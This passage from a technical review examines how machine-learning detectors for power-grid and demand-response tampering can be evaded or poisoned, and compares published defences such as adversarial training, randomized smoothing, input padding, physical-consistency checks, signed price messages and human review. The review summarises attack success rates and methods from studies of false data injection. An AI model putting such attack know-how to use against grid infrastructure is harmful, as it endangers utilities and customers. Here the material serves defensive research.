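Naive Bayes was an early target of evasion because email providers and users relied on it to filter spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described filtering as a game in which the spammer changes messages, with a penalty for each change, and the filter adapts. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied spammers who pad messages with words common in legitimate mail. Adding at most 150 words got half of the blocked messages through, and spammers who could test messages on the filter needed at most 30 words to do the same.

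Each feature adds to or subtracts from a naive Bayes score by its own amount, whatever the values of the others, so someone who knows the learned distributions can study one feature at a time and see which ones matter most. Features also contribute separately to a logistic regression score. In a random forest, the effect of one feature can depend on many others, so studying them separately is not enough. With naive Bayes or logistic regression, the defender can also see exactly which readings kept a suspicious hour below the alarm threshold.

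An attacker has less freedom to alter electricity data than email. A spammer can add harmless words without spoiling the advertisement, but someone who falsifies hourly consumption has to account for daily totals, bills and other meters. A change that makes one feature look normal may also make another look suspicious. The spam results therefore explain the weakness but do not show how often an attack on a demand-management detector would succeed.

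The test by Mutua and colleagues comes closer, although it does not involve demand management. They used data from a laboratory power system with two generators and four relays, the devices that open circuit breakers when they detect a fault. The classifiers received 128 features, 116 of them electrical measurements and the rest from logs, and had to separate attacks from normal operation and natural faults. The researchers split the data into two similar halves, trained the detectors on one, and gave the other to the attacker to build substitutes for those detectors. The table shows each detector's accuracy under two methods of altering the data, the first of which was tested with both small and large changes.

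| Classifier | Unaltered data | First method, very small changes | First method, large changes | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 94.6% | 92.4% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Random forest | 84.7% | 82.7% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 55.3% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

In the worst case, naive Bayes lost 28 percentage points, compared with 24 for XGBoost and 21 for the random forest. Mutua and colleagues suggest that naive Bayes is more sensitive to altered data.

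But naive Bayes performed poorly even before the data was altered. The two classes were of equal size, according to the paper, so guessing would be right half the time. Four sensors measuring the same small grid produce many correlated features, and naive Bayes may have started poorly because it counts these as separate evidence. The 29% accuracy shows that the altered data pushed many scores to the wrong side of the threshold, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a naive Bayes detector that worked well beforehand would lose.

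Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. With classes of equal size, XGBoost's accuracy and recall of 94.6% would require a precision of at least 94.6%, but the paper reports 90.75%. The classes may therefore have been unequal in the test, which would change the score expected from guessing.

Other checks would probably have detected the altered data. In Mutua and colleagues' unaltered example, all four relays report a frequency within 0.02 hertz of 60. After the largest changes, they report between 62.4 and 62.7 hertz, which a simple rule against implausible values would reject. Even in the mildest example, the relays' readings differ by about 0.4 hertz, compared with 0.004 before the change. Relays on the same small grid should normally report almost the same frequency, so comparing their readings would also expose the change. Mutua and colleagues conclude that such an attack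 could damage equipment, but a false reading does not itself change the grid's frequency.

The published attack rates for demand management do not show how vulnerable naive Bayes is. None of the three studies by Zhang and Sikdar included it, and their pass rates of 91% and 76% are for neural networks. A naive Bayes detector could do better or worse against the same altered forecasts. Its recall may be low even without evasion, as it was in the test by Dayaratne and colleagues.

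### Poisoning a pricing model

An evasion attack leaves the trained model unchanged, whereas poisoning changes what the model learns. Acharya, Dvorkin and Karri (2021), in *Causative Cyberattacks on Online Learning-based Automated Demand Response Systems*, studied the second problem for a company that pays customers to use less electricity at peak times. The company does not know in advance how strongly customers will respond, so it learns from earlier events. Its model for each customer is a straight line:

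reduction = *a* × payment per kWh + *c*

The slope *a* measures how strongly the customer responds to money, and *c* is a constant. After each event, the company compares the actual reduction with the prediction and corrects its estimates. If false responses make *a* look smaller than it is, the company concludes it has to pay more. For example, if *c* is zero and the estimate of *a* is 5% too low, the payment for the same planned reduction rises by about 5%.

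Acharya and colleagues took data from more than 20 demand-response events at a New York University building and divided the reductions among 50 simulated customers. They then simulated an attacker who wanted the company to underestimate the slope by 5%. The attack required 65 events and false responses from about 30% of the customers, chosen for their influence on the model. As a result, the company offered higher payments, but the total reduction still matched what it had promised the utility, so it had no shortfall to investigate.

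The attack is slow because it takes 65 events, about three times as many as the original data contained. The attacker could succeed sooner by letting the total reduction miss its target, but the company might notice. The result comes from a simulation in which customers respond almost exactly as the straight-line model assumes. Real responses vary more, which could hide false responses but also make the estimate harder to steer.

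In a second experiment in the same paper, Acharya and colleagues multiplied the payment announced for a single event by 50 and simulated the effect on the university's small grid. Demand fell sharply when the event began and jumped when it ended, which moved the frequency nearly 2% above and below its normal value. This was not poisoning, because the false price signal caused the harm directly, without any model having to learn from it.

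The poisoned model set payments rather than detecting attacks, so the study gives no recall or false-alarm rate. False readings could poison a naive Bayes detector in a similar way if they entered its record of normal hours, but the pricing experiment does not show how quickly the detector's performance would fall.

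## Which defences have been tested and what they cost

Researchers have tried to make detectors harder to evade by changing the training data, adding noise or extra inputs, and combining several models. Most of these defences raised recall on altered attacks. However, few tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence, and no test measured how well a defended naive Bayes detector resists evasion. Physics-based checks can catch some false data that classifiers miss, and controls that need no classifier can limit the damage when detection fails.

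### Training on altered attacks

Adversarial training shows the model altered attacks with their correct labels. In its usual form it solves two problems at once:

minimise, over all models, the average of [ max over δ of loss(*x* + δ, *y*) ]

The inner step searches for the small change δ to a case *x* that makes the model's error largest. The outer step then adjusts the model to reduce that error. The designer has to set the maximum size of δ in advance, so the method offers no particular protection against larger or different changes.

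Hoque and colleagues retrained their six-class random forest in this way. The table shows macro-F1, which was 0.96 without evasion.

| Attacker | Original forest | Retrained forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tries random changes | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Uses a neural network as a substitute | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adapts to the forest's answers, changing electrical features | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Does the same but also changes traffic features | 0.34 | 0.55 |

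The last two attackers learn from the outputs of the detector in use, so this is one of the few tests where an attacker could respond to a defence. However, Hoque and colleagues do not say explicitly that they repeated the search against the retrained forest. They also give no score for that forest on unaltered data, so it is unknown whether retraining worsened its performance there.

In a simulated 14-node grid, retraining raised recall on attacks altered to evade detection from 26% to 53%, so the detector still missed almost half of them. Retraining also lowered macro-F1 without evasion from 0.89 to 0.84.

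Adversarial training can also take much longer than ordinary training. In *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to detect false measurements on a simulated 118-node grid. Adversarial training increased training time from 10 seconds to about 650 and reduced accuracy on ordinary data from 98.9% to 96.5%. Recall under evasion ranged from 6% to 69%, depending on the attack's settings and the number of meters the attacker controlled.

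Adversarial training would not necessarily help naive Bayes. In the earlier single-reading example, normal hours have a mean of 0, attack hours have a mean of 2, and the alarm threshold is 3.3. Suppose the designer adds an equal number of altered attacks with a mean of 1. The Gaussian for attack hours then has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25, and overlaps more with the one for normal hours. A high reading is therefore weaker evidence of an attack, and the threshold rises to 3.6 if the prior stays the same. Recall falls from 9.7% to 5.5% on ordinary attacks and from 1.1% to 0.5% on altered ones. Retraining helps only if another feature still separates altered attacks from normal hours.

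### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can leave the trained model unchanged. The detector makes many copies of each case, adds random Gaussian noise to each copy, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. A small change by an attacker then succeeds only if it pushes most of the copies across the decision boundary. This takes more computing time, because a hundred copies need a hundred classifications.

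Smoothing raised macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.80, almost as much as adversarial training did, against the attacker who changes electrical features in response to the forest's outputs. Hoque and colleagues report that smoothing also raised the false-alarm rate on normal data to 9.1%. At two windows a second, that is a false alarm every five or six seconds.

It is less clear that smoothing caused those alarms, because the paper does not give their rate before smoothing in the same test. In another test, the original forest misclassified about 9% of normal windows, so it may have been unsuitable for continuous use even without the defence.

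Smoothing does not change the decisions of some simple classifiers. If each feature has the same variance in both classes, the Gaussian naive Bayes score is a weighted sum of the features. Symmetric noise is then as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so with enough noisy copies the majority vote matches the original decision. The same is true of logistic regression.

### Combining three networks

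An ensemble combines several models in the hope that data altered to fool one will not fool the others. Zhang and Sikdar used this idea in 2024 to defend a detector of false demand forecasts. Three neural networks each turn a forecast's 48 half-hourly values into a list of features, and a final layer classifies the combined list.

For every attack in the training data, they also added a noisy copy in which 24 of the values rise by an average of μ and the other 24 fall by the same average. They weighted each training error by how far the predicted probability was from the truth, so an attack with a predicted probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.9 and one with 0.8 gets 0.2.

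They compared this detector with three single networks given standard adversarial training. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall on ordinary data.

| Detector | Altered forecasts that passed | Recall on ordinary attacks | False alarms on ordinary forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, convolutional | 21.6% | 64.8% | 0.18% |
| Standard training, recurrent | 30.9% | 65.9% | 0.29% |
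| Standard training, feed-forward | 37.5% | 64.1% | 0.21% |
| Combined, μ = 0.2 | 18.1% | 67.3% | 0.37% |
| Combined, μ = 0.5 | 26.9% | 67.7% | 0.24% |
| Combined, μ = 0.8 | 43.8% | 66.9% | 0.21% |

Both kinds of training helped considerably. An undefended convolutional network let through 57% of the altered forecasts, compared with 22% for the best standard detector and 18% for the best version of the new method. However, that version raised about twice as many false alarms on ordinary data as the best standard detector. With the wrong noise level, the new method did worse than all three standard detectors. Zhang and Sikdar did not test their three changes separately, so the small gain may come simply from using three networks instead of one.

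The best version of the defended network was 98% accurate on ordinary data, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 95% accurate. The defended network missed a third of the ordinary attacks. The defence probably didn't cause this, because the undefended network in the researchers' 2021 study missed a similar share.

The best version also flagged 360 of 798 altered forecasts labelled "normal" (45%), compared with 27% for the best standard detector. These forecasts appear to be failed attempts to create an attack, since none contained the 0.1% rise that counts as one. The detector therefore often failed to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, although a utility might want to know about such tampering anyway. The 45% is not a false-alarm rate for honest customers, because these were not genuine customer forecasts.

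Zhang and Sikdar tested the defence against an attacker with no knowledge of it. They used forecasts designed to fool the original networks and chose training noise with a similar shape. An attacker who studied the defended detector might do better.

### Forecasts that follow the attack

Adversarial training can also help a detector that compares consumption with a forecast. In *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, Madabhushi and Dewri used neural networks to predict a household's next reading from the previous 60. If an attacker switches on a large load for three hours, the network soon predicts high consumption too, so the forecast error shrinks and the alarm stops.

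To prevent this, they changed the last of the 60 readings by 4 to 13 kilowatts in 5% of the training cases but kept the true next reading as the target, so the network learned not to follow sudden jumps. They then simulated 2,000 attacks that added between 1 and 100 kilowatts to between 5% and 100% of the readings. The table gives averages for a household whose readings were one minute apart.

| Network | Training | Recall | False-alarm rate |
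|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Ordinary | 55.3% | 48.4% |
| Feed-forward | Adversarial, repeated steps | 98.6% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent | Ordinary | 51.4% | 44.1% |
| Recurrent | Adversarial, one step | 95.1% | 12.2% |
| Recurrent | Adversarial, repeated steps | 55.7% | 38.7% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | Ordinary | 96.4% | 5.9% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | Adversarial, repeated steps | 96.3% | 5.3% |

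The benefit depended heavily on the network. The feed-forward network improved from near guessing to the best result, while the combined network had little room to improve. For the recurrent network, searching for altered readings in several steps worked much worse than searching in one. For the feed-forward network, changing readings at random worked about as well as calculating the changes, so a manufacturer of cheap meters could avoid most of the extra computation.

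Many of the simulated attacks were easy to detect, because few homes could draw anything close to 100 kilowatts. When the added load grew gradually, recall for the retrained feed-forward network fell from 98.6% to 81.4%.

False alarms would probably be more frequent in everyday use than in the test. Madabhushi and Dewri set the threshold for this network so that 20% of scores on attack-free validation data exceeded it. At that rate, a household that was not under attack would trigger 288 false alarms a day. The test rates may be lower because each score is the current error divided by the average of all earlier errors, and the simulated attacks raised that average.

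The attacker in this study knew nothing about the detector and only added load, so the results do not show whether the retrained networks can withstand deliberate evasion. Madabhushi and Dewri also list a 2024 study by Wang and Govindarasu that used adversarial training with Gaussian naive Bayes on network traffic, but it did so to make up for unbalanced training data.

### Extra inputs the attacker cannot predict

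Input padding changes the list of numbers that reaches the classifier. Li and colleagues placed a random number of zeros before the 186 measurements and the rest after them. With *z* zeros in total, the measurements can start in *z* + 1 positions. If an altered attack worked in only one position, the expected recall would be

1 − 1 / (*z* + 1)

or 50% with one zero and 90% with nine. The measured recall did not follow this formula exactly, because some altered attacks also worked in other positions.

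On ordinary data, padding lowered accuracy from 98.9% to about 96% and recall from 98.6% to about 95%, so the share of missed attacks more than tripled. Li and colleagues consider this loss slight. They assumed that the attacker could know how the padding worked but not which position the detector would choose. They concede that an attacker who planned for several positions could eventually get past the defence.

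Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, replaced the zeros with random values that resemble real measurements. Their program finds the features that matter least for a case and draws extra values from those features' distributions. They tested it on four simulated grids with 14 to 300 nodes. The table shows the average share of altered attacks detected.

| Defence | Altered attacks detected |
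|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% |
| Padding with zeros | 93.8% |
| Padding with realistic values | 93.9% |

Padding with realistic values worked no better on average than padding with zeros. It did slightly better on two grids and slightly worse on the other two. Riya and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about the zeros could exploit them, but they did not test this and left adaptive attackers for future work. Their attacker knew the model and its training data but not the padding, so almost any unexpected change to the inputs might have disrupted the attack.

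The new padding tripled the size of the network and raised training time from 10 to 35 seconds, but the time per classification rose only from 0.8 to 0.9 milliseconds. Riya and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on ordinary data negligible but give no figure. Three entries in their reference list have placeholder authors, such as "Author, A.", which is a reason to wait for an independent test.

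Padding with realistic values would have almost no effect on naive Bayes. The extra values come from the same distributions whether or not the case is an attack, so their likelihood ratio is about 1 and the score barely changes.

### Checks based on physical consistency

Readings from the same grid have to agree with one another, as in the earlier example where four homes reported 13 kilowatt-hours and the substation measured 16. Operators of the main grid make a similar comparison with state estimation. A program finds the voltages and voltage angles that best fit all the readings, then measures the remaining disagreement:

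*J* = Σ (reading − fitted value)² / σ²

Here σ² is the expected noise variance of each reading. The standard check raises an alarm if *J* is too large, but it misses false readings that fit another possible state of the grid. In a simulation by Hoque and colleagues, *J* averaged 43.6 both with and without such an attack.

They therefore added a check on whether the estimated state looks normal. On a cold evening, demand rises in most places at once, so voltages and angles across the grid change together. In the 14-node simulation, six patterns described the normal variation of 27 quantities well. The check measures how far the current state *q* lies from the closest combination *Pq* of those patterns:

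distance = ‖*q* − *Pq*‖

A false change to one angle usually breaks the pattern. The distance depends on the size of the change, not its speed, which gives this check an advantage over a CUSUM test on forecast errors. The table shows the share of attacks detected when an attacker slowly shifted one angle. Each figure is based on 50 trials.

| Shift per step | 14 nodes: forecast errors | 14 nodes: patterns | 118 nodes: forecast errors | 118 nodes: patterns |
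|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

On the larger grid, the pattern check became unreliable somewhere below 0.05° per step. On that grid, it raised false alarms in 1.1% of attack-free sequences, compared with 6.7% for the forecast-error test. Each sequence was only 40 steps long, so if a step took one minute, a rate of 1.1% would mean a false alarm about every two and a half days.

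An attacker who changed several parts of the grid together could stay closer to the normal patterns. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test the check against such an attacker. They also used synthetic loads, and seasonal changes in real loads could add patterns that the check has not learned.

*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies small changes to readings that still shift the estimated state by more than 5%. Its method learns from past data which combinations of readings normally stay near zero. In a loop of three identical lines, for example, the power flow on one line must equal the sum of the flows on the other two. The method scales all readings taken at one moment by the same number, because scaling each sensor separately would distort such relationships.

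The check worked on simulated grids of 14 to 118 nodes until sensor noise reached about 0.01 per unit, or 1% of the base value used to express the readings. Above that level, attacks were indistinguishable from normal variation. Opening a circuit breaker also changes the relationships, so the program has to learn them again after major switching.

The attacker in this study had many past readings but not an exact model of the grid. According to Li and colleagues, the detectable trace of an attack shrinks with the square root of the number of past readings the attacker has, so four times as many readings would halve the trace. An attacker with an exact model would leave no trace that this check could detect.

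False readings can also agree too well. With 72 readings and 27 unknown quantities, as in the 14-node simulation, ordinary noise should give a *J* of about 45 and a value below 26 only about 1% of the time. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) point out in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that neural networks trained to reproduce measurements tend to leave out random noise, so their test also raises an alarm when *J* is unusually low. It detected up to 99% of false data from three such networks, while the standard check detected at most 5% at a similar false-alarm rate. The test relies on a weakness of those particular networks, and Liu and colleagues did not consider attackers who adapt to it.

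These methods suit the main grid, where there are more readings than unknown quantities. A neighbourhood may have only household meters and one substation meter. Comparing the substation reading with the sum of the household readings can show that some consumption is missing, but not which home failed to report it or whether a price message is false.

### Controls that do not depend on a classifier

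A digital signature deals with false prices more directly. The utility signs each price with a secret key, and the water heater's controller uses a matching public key to check that nobody has changed the message. The message also needs a time stamp, or an attacker could resend last night's low price at six in the evening. Signing requires no attack data or alarm threshold, but somebody has to manage the keys and replace them if they leak. Signatures do not help if an attacker controls the utility's pricing server or the heater itself.

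If devices are hijacked, a limit on how fast they can change load can give batteries and power stations time to respond. If an attacker switches on 100,000 water heaters of 4.5 kilowatts each at the same moment, demand jumps by 450 megawatts. If each heater first waits a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by an average of 0.75 megawatts a second. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new private charging points to have a random delay of this kind, up to ten minutes by default.

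The delay does not reduce the total load, and it works only if the attacker cannot disable it remotely. In normal operation, it also prevents heaters from helping to stabilise the grid's frequency within seconds.

Human review can catch errors when the classifier is unsure. Hoque and colleagues sent a person the 20% of windows with the least certain predictions, which contained 88% of the forest's errors. Macro-F1 was 0.956 on all windows and 0.993 on those that remained. But the 20% was about 306 windows from less than 13 minutes of data, or one every two and a half seconds. No person could investigate them at that rate, so an operator would have to group related windows or review far fewer.

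These results also come from shuffled data with no evasion attempts. An attacker who adapts to the detector can look for false data that the detector confidently classifies as normal, and the reviewer would never see those cases. Reviewers therefore also need to check some confident decisions against information the classifier did not have, such as readings from a second meter or a call to the customer.

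In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to train staff in the risks of AI and to check that it suits the task before adopting it. They also ask operators to test models continually, keep people responsible for oversight, provide a safe fallback if the AI fails, and include AI failures in their incident plans. For a demand-management detector, a safe fallback could be to return heaters to a fixed schedule when the operator no longer trusts the alarms or the prices.
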